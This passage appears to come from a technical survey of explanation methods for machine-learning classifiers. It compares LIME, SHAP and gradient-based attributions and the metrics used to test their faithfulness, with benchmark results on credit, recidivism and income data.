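LIME first makes altered inputs by switching off random parts of the original, then runs the model on each one. It weights each altered input by π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original. The user sets σ, the kernel width, which controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME then fits a sparse linear model with at most K features. Ribeiro and colleagues select these features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit their coefficients by weighted least squares. With 5,000 altered inputs, explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees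 took less than three seconds on their laptop.

KernelSHAP solves the same kind of regression with different weights. LIME gives less weight to inputs with more changes, while KernelSHAP's weights fall at first but rise again for nearly empty subsets. LIME also does not force its linear model through the original prediction, so its scores need not add up to any particular difference in output. The LIME software returns R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the linear model accounts for. A low R² is a sign that one score per feature is a poor summary of the classifier near this input.

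### LIME for tables

By default, LIME divides each continuous column into four bins with equal numbers of training rows. To make each altered row, it picks one of the four bins at random in each column and draws a value from inside that bin (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). The linear model's only inputs are whether each value is in the same bin as the applicant's. A score therefore measures the effect of being in the applicant's bin instead of one of the other three.

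Suppose incomes in the credit example are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The applicant's income of 0.55 falls into the bin from 0.5 to 0.75, where the average income is 0.625. The average across the other three bins is 0.458. The model multiplies income by 2, so income's score on the logit scale is 2 × (0.625 − 0.458) = 0.33. Everyone with an income between 0.5 and 0.75 gets the same score. Someone with an income of 0.49 gets −0.33, because that income falls into the bin below. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that in general, given enough samples, the explanation depends only on which bins the input falls into, so it is stable within a bin and can change completely at a boundary.

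A binned LIME score is thus a kind of contribution, measured against the other bins. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that binning removes the obvious link between LIME and the gradient. Binning also makes the explanation less local, because the altered rows come from the whole range of the data (*Explainability Fact Sheets*, 2019). The weights are supposed to correct for this, but the default kernel width, 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, is so wide that a row in which every value is in a different bin from the applicant's still counts 41% as much as the applicant's own row.

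A simpler variant drops the bins. In their paper linking LIME to SmoothGrad, Agarwal and colleagues add normally distributed noise to the input, query the model, and fit an ordinary linear model to the actual values. They use no distance weights, because most of the noisy copies are already close to the original. If the noise has the same variance σ² in every column and is independent between columns, the score of feature i tends to

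cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²,

where a is a noisy copy and cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. This is the average slope around the input. In the credit example the slope is the same everywhere, so LIME with Gaussian noise recovers (2, −1, 0.5), whatever the amount of noise. For the probability, with very little noise, each score would be about 0.23 times as large and the ranking would be the same.

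A LIME score can measure either a feature's contribution or the model's sensitivity to it, depending on one setting. In the credit example, the noisy version of LIME ranks income first, as plain gradients did, while SHAP ranks debt first, as integrated gradients did.

### LIME for text

The text version of LIME first draws the number of distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then chooses that many words at random (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). On average it deletes slightly more than half of the text. By default it removes every occurrence of a chosen word, so "good" gets one score even if it appears ten times. For classifiers that use word order, as neural networks generally do, LIME's documentation recommends a setting that scores each position separately and replaces each deleted word with a placeholder.

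The weight of an altered text depends only on the share of words deleted. At the default kernel width, the weight is 0.50 for a text with half its words missing, 0.14 with three quarters missing, and 0.0003 for an empty text. Text LIME is therefore much more local by default than table LIME.

Deleting a word compares the model's output with and without it, so the score measures the word's contribution. Mardaoui and Garreau confirmed this for LIME on linear models that use TF-IDF, a number for each word that is high if the word is frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. They found that a word's LIME score is approximately the model's weight for the word multiplied by the word's TF-IDF value, much like gradient × input.

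### The "not good" example

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these probabilities of "positive":

| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 |
| good | 0.9 |
| not | 0.4 |
| not good | 0.1 |

We can build "not good" from the empty text in two orders. If "not" comes first, it lowers the probability by 0.1, and "good" then lowers it by another 0.3. If "good" comes first, it raises the probability by 0.4, and "not" then lowers it by 0.8. The averages are −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good". They add up to −0.40, the change from 0.5 for the empty text to 0.1 for "not good".

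For LIME, suppose first that all four texts count equally. The best-fitting linear model then has coefficients equal to the SHAP values, −0.45 and +0.05, though this match is not guaranteed with more than two words. Its intercept is 0.675, so it predicts a probability of 0.275 for "not good" instead of 0.1. It is off by 0.175 on each of the four texts, and its R² is 0.63.

Now let the weights fall with the number of deleted words.

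| Method | Weight of "not good" | Weight of each single word | Weight of the empty text | Score of "not" | Score of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | – | – | – | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| LIME, moderately local | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.66 | −0.16 |
| LIME, very local | 1 | close to 0 | far closer to 0 | −0.80 | −0.30 |

In the last row, the empty text has almost no weight, so the linear model fits the other three texts almost perfectly. Deleting "not" from "not good" raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, so "not" gets −0.8. Deleting "good" raises it from 0.1 to 0.4, so "good" gets −0.3. The linear model would predict an impossible probability of 1.2 for the empty text, but that error has almost no effect on the fit.

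SHAP and very local LIME give "good" opposite signs, and both answers are correct. On its own, "not" changes the probability by −0.1 and "good" changes it by +0.4, so together they would take it from 0.5 to 0.8. The actual probability is 0.1, so the combination of the words accounts for another −0.7. SHAP splits this joint effect equally, giving −0.1 − 0.35 = −0.45 for "not" and 0.4 − 0.35 = +0.05 for "good". Very local LIME assigns the full −0.7 to each word, because deleting either one removes the whole joint effect. This gives −0.1 − 0.7 = −0.8 for "not" and 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 for "good", which add up to −1.1 although the probability fell by only 0.4.

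A reader needs the SHAP scores to divide the fall of 0.4 between the two words, and the very local LIME scores to find the effect of deleting one word from this sentence. Neither pair of scores shows that "good" is strongly positive without "not" and negative with it.

The same flip can happen on real text. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative score at a small kernel width and a positive one at the default.

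### Queries and random variation

The table compares the computation needed to explain one row with 20 features, using 100 background rows for SHAP and the default number of samples for KernelSHAP and LIME.

| Method | Work for one explanation | Same scores in every run? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward and backward pass | yes |
| Integrated gradients | usually 20–300 such passes | yes |
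| Exact Shapley values | about 105 million queries | yes, with a fixed background sample |
| KernelSHAP | 208,800 queries | no |
| TreeSHAP | no queries, reads the trees directly | yes |
| LIME | 5,000 queries | no |

KernelSHAP needs so many queries here because it queries the model once per background row for each of its 2,088 subsets. For larger problems, the SHAP documentation suggests using a single reference row or a small set of typical rows. With one background row, KernelSHAP would need fewer queries than LIME, but its scores would explain only how the prediction differs from the prediction for that row.

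KernelSHAP's scores vary between runs because it samples subsets of features at random. On a table with as few features as COMPAS, it can cover every subset, which removes this source of variation. The *Kernel SHAP* page for the R package kernelshap lists exact values as the default for up to eight features. The scores can still change if the user draws a new background sample. GradientSHAP's scores also vary, because it samples both the baselines and the points along the line from each baseline to the input.

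LIME's scores vary between runs because each run alters the input differently. Using more samples reduces this variation, but in simple random sampling, halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that text LIME's scores settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows, but their worst-case guarantee requires far more samples than anyone would run, and that number grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. For LIME with Gaussian noise, Agarwal and colleagues proved that the required number of samples grows much more slowly with the number of features. In their experiments, LIME's scores settled with far fewer samples than the theory required, and SmoothGrad's settled with even fewer.

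Users can also fix the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws. Every run then gives the same scores, but the scores are no more accurate.

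## How is faithfulness measured when the true explanation is unknown?

A credit dataset records whether each applicant repaid, but not why a neural network gave an applicant a particular probability, so researchers have no correct scores to check an attribution against. Some researchers explain models so simple that they already know the answer, or plant a known signal in the training data. Others change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. A third group removes the features rated important from the whole dataset and trains a new model on the rest.

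### Agreement with a model's coefficients

A logistic regression computes its logit as a weighted sum of the features, so its coefficients describe it completely. Agarwal and colleagues treat these coefficients as the correct explanation and compare each explanation with them in six ways.

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top-k features that are also in the key's top k |
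| Rank agreement | share that are in both top-k lists and in the same position |
| Sign agreement | share that are in both top-k lists and have the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and the same sign |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two full rankings |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of all pairs of features that are in the same order |

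For the first four, they repeat the calculation for every possible k and report the area under the resulting curve, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice of k.

In the credit example, the coefficients are 2 for income, −1 for debt and 0.5 for credit history. Plain gradients return these numbers and score perfectly on all six measures. SHAP's scores are 0.10, −0.50 and 0.30, which rank debt first, credit history second and income last. Its feature agreement is 0 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2. No feature is in the right position, only one of the three pairs is in the right order, and the rank correlation is −0.5.

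Yet SHAP's scores are the exact contributions for this model, while the answer key contains slopes. A fair key for SHAP would contain contributions, like the one Koenen and Wright used, and plain gradients failed against that key.

The coefficient test isn't very informative about gradients either, because a perfect score mostly confirms that the software works. The test is more useful for LIME with Gaussian noise, which estimates the coefficients from samples and can get them wrong.

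### Planted answers

Neural networks need explaining more than logistic regressions do. To get a reference explanation for a neural network, researchers can generate artificial data from a known rule and train the network on it. But the network may learn a different rule that works equally well, as Agarwal and colleagues showed with an example of correlated features.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) made images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge, then trained a network that reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. If both sets of objects had been treated as the correct answer, a faithful explanation of this network would have missed half of it and scored lower.

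Agarwal and colleagues try to prevent the problem by designing artificial data whose rows form well-separated clusters. The features are independent within each cluster, and in each cluster about a quarter of them determine the label. They prove that the most accurate model for such data follows the planted rule, but a trained network may not be the most accurate model. Even an ideal model must also identify a row's cluster, and it may need features that don't determine the label within that cluster. If SHAP replaces those features with values from another cluster, the output can change. SHAP will then correctly give them a score that the benchmark counts as a mistake.

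Zhang, Li and colleagues went further and set the weights of their networks by hand. One of these networks has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, and it finds the most common foreground colour in an image by counting pixels. The researchers therefore know exactly which pixels affect its output. However, a hand-built network may not behave like a trained one, and these networks work on images, not tables or text.

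In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in text data by inserting special tokens into training examples so that the tokens determined the label. In some versions a single token was enough, and in others the order of two tokens mattered. They checked that the trained classifier followed the shortcut before testing whether each attribution method ranked the planted tokens at the top. That check makes the ground truth much more trustworthy than one based on the data alone. But the ground truth covers only the planted tokens, so a method could rank those at the top and still rank the ordinary words of a review badly.

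### Adding noise to a table

PGI and PGU need no answer key. Agarwal and colleagues add a small amount of Gaussian noise to some of the features and measure how far the predicted probability moves:

PGI(k) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, with noise in the top-k features only,

PGU(k) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, with noise in all the other features only.

Here f is the predicted probability, x is the original row and x′ is a noisy copy. If the explanation ranks the features well, noise in the top features should change the output a lot (high PGI) and noise in the rest should change it little (low PGU). Both scores again combine the results for all values of k.

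Both measures use only the ranking of features and ignore the direction of their effects. If features are ranked by absolute score, an explanation with every sign reversed, so that debt appears to help an applicant and income to hurt, would get the same PGI as the correct one. The measures also depend on how the inputs are changed. Small noise tests sensitivity, so a feature whose effect has saturated will look unimportant, as it does with plain gradients.

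In the credit example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an average size of 0.08, so it moves the logit by an average of 0.16 through income, 0.08 through debt and 0.04 through credit history. This matches the gradient's ranking of the features. If the tester instead replaces one feature at a time with the reference applicant's value, the logit moves by 0.10 for income, 0.50 for debt and 0.30 for credit history, which matches SHAP's ranking.

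With more than one feature changed at once, the average movement of the logit is as follows.

| Number of features changed | Noise: gradient's top features | Noise: SHAP's top features | Replacement: gradient's top features | Replacement: SHAP's top features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The gradient scores better than SHAP on the noise test for both one and two features. On the replacement test, SHAP scores better for one feature but worse for two. SHAP's top two features are debt and credit history, and replacing them moves the logit by +0.50 and −0.30. These changes partly cancel, so SHAP scores worse even though it picked the two largest contributors. In the last row, all the features have changed, so every method gets the same score whatever its ranking.

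### Deleting words from a text

For reviews, Kroeger and colleagues adapted PGI and PGU by deleting words instead of adding noise. The more common measures for text come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by Jay DeYoung and colleagues in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. If R is the set of top-ranked words and p is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text, then

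comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without R),

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(R alone).

High comprehensiveness means the model needed the words in R. Low sufficiency means those words were enough, which is easy to misread because a good explanation gets a low score.

In the "not good" example, the classifier gives "not good" a 0.9 probability of being negative, "not" alone 0.6 and "good" alone 0.1. If an explanation ranks "not" first, its comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and its sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If it ranks "good" first, the two values swap. Both measures favour ranking "not" first, and SHAP and LIME also gave "not" the larger score. Neither measure shows which of those two methods gave "good" the right sign.

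Testers usually try several lengths of R and average the scores. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. Sentences in SST, its sentiment dataset, average 18 tokens, so 1% and 5% of an average sentence are both less than one token, and the scores at those lengths depend on how the software rounds. At any one length, the order of the selected words doesn't affect the score.

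Zhao and Aletras also use normalised versions, which compare the change in the prediction with the change when the whole input is removed. Without normalisation, if a model's predictions hardly change on an empty text, every explanation would look bad on comprehensiveness and good on sufficiency.

Unlike PGI, comprehensiveness keeps the sign of the change, which matters when a feature counts against the predicted class. The credit model gives our applicant a repayment probability of 0.634. Removing debt, by setting it to the reference value, raises this to 0.741, while removing credit history lowers it by 0.072. SHAP's result therefore depends on how the tester ranks its scores. Ranking by absolute size puts debt first and gives a bad comprehensiveness score of −0.107, whereas ranking from most positive to most negative puts credit history first and gives a good score of 0.072.

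### Checking the scores themselves

The measures so far use a ranking or a selection of features. Others use the actual scores to predict how much the output will change. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out the formula for one of these, infidelity:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])².

The list φ contains the attribution scores, and I is a perturbation that lists the amount subtracted from each feature. To compute φ·I, multiply each feature's score by the amount subtracted from it and add up the results. The second part is the actual change in output. Infidelity is zero if the scores predict every change exactly.

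Faithfulness correlation instead picks random groups of features, replaces each group with baseline values, and correlates the fall in the model's output with the sum of the group's scores. The maximum, 1, means that replacing groups with higher total scores always causes proportionately larger falls.

Infidelity multiplies a feature's score by the size of the change in that feature, as if the score were a slope, while faithfulness correlation adds scores up directly, as if they were contributions. In the credit example, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each feature, the gradient has a perfect infidelity of 0 and SHAP has 0.039. Replacing one feature at a time with its reference value gives SHAP a perfect faithfulness correlation of 1 and the gradient 0.72.

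Some benchmarks use similar measures. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) chose two for tabular data in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. Faithfulness estimate compares the explanation's scores with the changes in prediction when features are perturbed, and ranges from −1 to 1. Selectivity replaces features with a baseline one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and its value is lower (better) when the prediction falls quickly.

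Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, try to rebuild the model from its explanations. They average the explanation scores from many rows at each level of each feature, which gives one curve per feature. To predict the model's output for a new row, they read the score for each feature value off the curves and add the scores up. The measure is the R² between these predictions and the model's outputs, on rows not used for the explanations. It tests a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the explanation of a particular loan decision is right. It also can't reflect anything an explanation captures about how features combine.

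### Inputs the model has never seen

Deleting half the words of a review leaves text that no customer would write. The classifier still outputs a probability, but it was not trained to handle such text. If the probability falls sharply, the deleted words may have mattered, or the remaining text may just be a strange input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that outputs on such inputs partly reflect arbitrary factors such as the random initial weights. If so, a faithfulness test that relies on these outputs also partly measures those factors.

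Tables have the same problem, because replacing some of an applicant's features can create the same impossible combinations as independent replacement in SHAP. Adding Gaussian noise to one-hot columns would create, for example, an applicant who is 0.93 tenant and 0.05 home owner. Decision trees may suffer less than neural networks, because a tree can only return values that it learned from real rows, while a smooth model can produce extreme values far from the data. Selbæk and Hammer suggest this is why averaging over unrealistic rows distorted their neural networks more than their tree models, though they did not test it directly.

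Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar inputs can distort perturbation tests. They built one version of their colour-counting network that ignores colours outside its fixed list, and another that responds to them unpredictably, to imitate a trained network. They then ranked attribution methods with three perturbation tests and compared each ranking with the ranking based on the known answer.

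| Test | Rank correlation with the known answer, network ignores unfamiliar colours | Same, network responds unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (restore top pixels first) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (remove top pixels first) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (compare summed scores with the change in output) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three tests did worse on the network that behaved unpredictably, and insertion became useless. Insertion and deletion matched the known ranking only moderately even on the well-behaved network, so unfamiliar inputs can't be the only problem with these tests. It is unclear how far the numbers apply to text, because the unpredictable behaviour was built in deliberately.

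### Softer deletion

Zhao and Aletras try to reduce the problem by partly erasing words instead of deleting them. Their soft measures randomly set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero. For a token with attribution score a, each number is kept with probability a in the sufficiency test and 1 − a in the comprehensiveness test. With a score of 0.8 and an embedding of 768 numbers, about 614 are kept in the first test and 154 in the second. The measures then compare probabilities as before. Because they use every token's score, the tester doesn't have to choose how many words count as important.

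They tested whether this is an improvement using diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a measure scores a real explanation better than a random one. The real explanations came from five methods, including integrated gradients and gradient × input but not LIME or SHAP, on four text datasets. Diagnosticity rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency.

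These figures are low for measures that many papers rely on, given that a coin toss would score 0.5. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, because the formulas count every rise in probability as zero and the check does not count a tie as a success. The check also assumes that a real explanation is more faithful than a random one, which is in doubt when a method performs badly.

The soft formulas also give a perfect score on both tests to an explanation that assigns 1 to every token, even though it doesn't distinguish important words from unimportant ones. The sufficiency test removes nothing, so the probability doesn't fall. The comprehensiveness test removes everything, so the probability falls as far as it does for an empty input, and the normalised score is 1. Testers can avoid this by rescaling the token scores so that every explanation removes the same total amount, but the result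 then depends on the rescaling. The soft tests also still give the model inputs it hasn't seen, such as an embedding with only a fifth of its numbers left.

Researchers use both soft measures and full deletion. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) adopted the soft measures in *EvalxNLP*, a toolkit for testing explanations of text classifiers, because they consider full deletion inaccurate. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still tests LIME and KernelSHAP by fully deleting the top 10% to 50% of tokens.

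### Retraining after removal

Another way to address the model's unfamiliarity with damaged inputs is to retrain it on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) did this for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The method has four steps.

1. Explain the trained model's prediction for every example in the training and test data.
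2. In each example, replace the top-ranked share of the features, for instance 10%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data, and repeat for larger shares.

A steep fall in accuracy is evidence in the method's favour, especially if removing the same number of features at random reduces accuracy less. The new model was trained on inputs with missing features, so such inputs are no longer outside its training distribution.

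However, ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained model, not the model that the explanations describe. In the table with both annual and monthly income, suppose the original model uses only the annual figure. A faithful explanation ranks annual income first. When ROAR removes it, the new model learns to use monthly income and accuracy stays the same, so ROAR counts the correct explanation as a failure.

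Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) proposed a recursive version for text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. After each round of removal and retraining, they explain the new model and use its scores to choose what to remove next. In the income example, the second explanation would rank monthly income first. Removing that column too would lower accuracy, and the explanation method would be credited with finding both columns. This handles redundant features, but the test now covers a series of models, so it is even weaker evidence about the one a bank is using.

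Retraining can also be misleading because the positions of the removed words can reveal the class. If a method always highlights the first word of a positive review and the last word of a negative one, the new model can classify reviews accurately from the position of the gap alone. The method would then look unfaithful, however important the words it picked were.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Testing four methods at ten levels of removal, with five training runs each to average out random variation, requires training 200 new models. That is manageable for a small table of credit data but computationally demanding for a large language model. ROAR reports accuracy over a whole test set, so it can't show whether any single explanation is faithful.

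### Models trained to accept masked words

Hase and colleagues also proposed including inputs with missing words in the model's training. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) develops this idea using language models that have already learned to fill in words hidden behind a special mask token. When adapting such a model to a classification task, Madsen and colleagues also train it on examples with anywhere from none to all of the words masked. A tester can then mask the top-ranked words of a review and use the same model's output, without retraining for each explanation. Madsen and colleagues used statistical tests to check that masked texts were no longer unusual inputs for the model.

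This answers the objection more directly than ROAR does, because it tests the same model that the explanation describes. But the developer has to plan for it. To use it on a classifier already in service, a bank would have to retrain that classifier, and the retrained version may rely on different words from the original.

### Do the measures agree?

Shanklin and colleagues show that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different explanation first for the same prediction. Their example has four features and an output of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three explanations, and compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness using each one's top two features.

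| Scores given to the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation gives the exact effect of removing each feature alone, which is what infidelity tests here. But features 3 and 4 can partly substitute for each other. Removing only one of them lowers the output by 2 or 1, while removing both lowers it by 19, so comprehensiveness is highest for the explanation that ranks them on top. Features 2 and 3 preserve the most output on their own, which gives the second explanation the best sufficiency. The metrics disagree even though this example has no sampling error and no unusual neural network.

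Some measures tend to agree on real models. *DocXEval* (2026) compared the rankings that different measures produce on models that process documents with both text and images. Four measures correlated strongly with one another: faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate, sufficiency and AOPC, which averages the fall in output as more top-ranked features are removed. Infidelity did not correlate with any other faithfulness measure. The agreement among the four is only limited reassurance, because measures that all remove or replace features can share the same errors.

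Even a small change to a faithfulness measure can affect its results. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) compared a conventional faithfulness measure with a rank-based version, using LIME, SHAP and a rule-based method on three credit datasets. The correlations between the two versions were 0.79, 0.72 and 0.80. These are high, but two methods with close scores could still rank differently under the two versions.

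Agreement can't show which measure is right, so Selbæk and Hammer tested six measures on deliberately damaged explanations. They took curves from SHAP, LIME and two other methods on 13 real tables, then added noise or shuffled the curves' values. A good measure should score the original better than the damaged copy. Faithfulness correlation did so in 98% of comparisons on average, and the measure based on rebuilding the model did so in 97%, a difference too small to rank one above the other.

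Infidelity worked under heavy noise but failed on shuffled explanations, ranking the original above the shuffled copy only 35% of the time. Selbæk and Hammer argue that it failed because shuffling preserves the sizes of the scores, and infidelity mostly tests size. A mismatch of units may also have played a part, because their scores were contributions and infidelity with Gaussian noise treats scores as slopes. Complexity and sparseness, which measure how concentrated an explanation is on a few features, favoured the damaged copy about two times in three. They were never meant to measure faithfulness, but benchmarks often report them next to measures that were.

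This experiment is better at exposing bad measures than at confirming good ones, because telling an explanation from a shuffled copy is much easier than telling SHAP from LIME when both are roughly right. When Selbæk and Hammer ranked the four methods separately for each combination of dataset and model, the rankings from their measure and from faithfulness correlation had an average rank correlation of only 0.45, although both measures had passed the damage test almost perfectly.

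Shanklin and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement is not measurement error. "Income scored highest" can mean that a small change in income would move the output most, that the prediction would fall if this income were removed, or that income alone would nearly be enough to produce the prediction. PGI with small noise tests the first claim, comprehensiveness the second, and sufficiency the third. An explanation can be right about one claim and wrong about another.

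## Which methods score best on recidivism, credit and income data?

On these data, plain gradients, integrated gradients and LIME usually score best in tests that add a little noise to the features, and SHAP scores much lower. But in some tests that remove features, the methods have similar scores, and in others SHAP scores higher than LIME.

### The OpenXAI benchmark

Agarwal and colleagues, who first released OpenXAI in 2022, trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units on each of their datasets. They then explained each model's predictions for up to 1,000 test rows per dataset, using six attribution methods and, as a control, random scores. German Credit had only about 200 test rows, out of 1,000 rows in total.

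LIME ran with Gaussian noise and without bins, and integrated gradients ran without multiplying by the distance from the baseline, so both measured slopes, as plain gradients do. SHAP was Captum's version of KernelSHAP, which measures contributions instead.

For the noise tests, the team made 100 altered copies of each row. They rescaled continuous features to run from 0 to 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and they switched discrete features with a probability of about 8%. Both kinds of change have the same average size.

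The models' accuracy varied widely across datasets. Both models classified about 85% of test rows correctly on COMPAS, 83–85% on Adult, 72–74% on HELOC and 93–94% on Give Me Some Credit. On German Credit, logistic regression reached only 64% and the neural network 61.5%. About 70% of applicants in that dataset are good risks, so classifying every applicant as a good risk would have been more accurate. The team weighted the classes to balance them in training, which may account for part of the shortfall. An explanation can still be faithful to a model this inaccurate, though few people would want to use the model.

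For logistic regression, the table shows feature agreement, the share of an explanation's top features that are also among the features with the largest coefficients.

| Dataset | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients | LIME | Gradient × input | SHAP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.209 |
| German Credit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.171 | 0.172 | 0.129 |
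| HELOC | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.910 | 0.205 | 0.195 | 0.149 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.197 |
| Adult | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.924 | 0.359 | 0.363 | 0.188 |

Gradients scored perfectly because the answer key is the model's coefficients, which are its slopes. LIME had to estimate the coefficients from noisy copies of each row. It nearly always found the right features but did not always rank them in the right order. On HELOC, 68.2% of its top features were in the correct position. SHAP computes each feature's contribution, which this answer key does not contain. It did only moderately better than random scores on four datasets and worse than random on Give Me Some Credit.

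These figures appear to be averages over only the top quarter of the features, because that matches the random scores for all five datasets. For COMPAS, this means the number of top features, k, is 1 or 2. The paper describes the figures as averages over every possible k, but a random ranking of seven features would then score about 0.57 on COMPAS, not 0.209. The table therefore mostly shows whether a method finds the few features with the largest coefficients.

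PGI, the average change in predicted probability when noise is added to the top-ranked features, produced a similar order for logistic regression, but it did not exactly track agreement with the coefficients. On Adult, LIME had a slightly higher PGI than the gradients, 0.126 against 0.124, although it matched the coefficients less well. On German Credit, SHAP and gradient × input had a feature agreement of only 0.17 but the same PGI as the gradients, 0.026. PGU, which adds noise to the other features and should be low, was better there for the gradients, at 0.035 against 0.040 for SHAP.

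A neural network has no coefficients to check explanations against, so the team could use only PGI and PGU to evaluate explanations of the networks. These are the PGI scores.

| Dataset | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients | LIME | Gradient × input | SHAP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.035 |
| German Credit | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.063 | 0.030 |
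| HELOC | 0.081 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| Adult | 0.230 | 0.233 | 0.230 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.069 |

On Adult, adding noise to the features that plain gradients ranked highest changed the predicted probability by 23 percentage points on average. This average change is called PGI. For SHAP's top features it was seven points, no better than for features picked at random. Adding noise to the features that SHAP ranked low changed the probability by 22 points, though there were more of them. SHAP did better on COMPAS, where its PGI was twice that of random scores. On the diabetes and heart disease datasets, SHAP again had the lowest PGI of the six methods, but the gaps were smaller than on Adult.

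German Credit is the exception, because gradient × input (0.065) and SHAP (0.063) score higher on its neural network than plain gradients and LIME (both 0.056). Each average has a standard error of 0.004, so much of the difference could be due to chance. Among the five datasets in the table, German Credit has the fewest test rows, the least accurate network and, after one-hot coding, the most columns. These results are weak evidence that SHAP is better on credit data, but they show that the usual order is not guaranteed.

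In OpenXAI's paper, plain and integrated gradients have a large lead over gradient × input for the neural network on HELOC, with PGIs of 0.081 and 0.079 against 0.046. The project's online leaderboard doesn't show this lead. It lists a PGI of 0.24 for both plain and integrated gradients and 0.25 for gradient × input, which also has the better PGU, 0.23 against 0.26 for the other two. The leaderboard's PGIs are so much higher than the paper's that they probably come from larger perturbations, a different model or both. For logistic regression on HELOC, the leaderboard still has plain gradients slightly ahead, with a PGI of 0.129 against 0.123.

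Agarwal and colleagues also measured stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Integrated gradients tended to be the most stable method. LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad were far less stable, although LIME and SmoothGrad were among the most faithful. A method that gave every applicant the same explanation would be perfectly stable, so a stable method isn't necessarily faithful.

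An average can also hide differences between groups. PGU differed between men and women for several methods, most notably SHAP and gradient × input on Adult.

### A second study on recidivism, credit and income

Kroeger and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) ran the same kinds of tests on 100 test rows per dataset, mainly to find out whether a language model can explain another model. On the recidivism data, GPT-4 saw 16 noisy examples per prediction and ranked the features more faithfully than SHAP and almost as faithfully as gradients and LIME.

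The networks in the main comparison had three hidden layers and correctly classified 77% of the test rows for recidivism, 88% for credit-card default and 80% for Adult. The table gives the PGI scores for these networks, averaged over every possible number of top features.

| Dataset | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients | LIME | Gradient × input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism (COMPAS) | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.164 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
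| Credit-card default | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.186 | 0.152 | 0.146 |
| Adult | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.130 | 0.149 |

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and LIME again perform about equally well, and SHAP and gradient × input do worse. With only 100 rows, the standard errors are 0.010 to 0.014. The gaps on Adult and credit-card default are much larger than that, but the gap on recidivism is less than twice the standard error. Because every method explained the same rows, the recidivism difference may be more certain than the separate standard errors would indicate.

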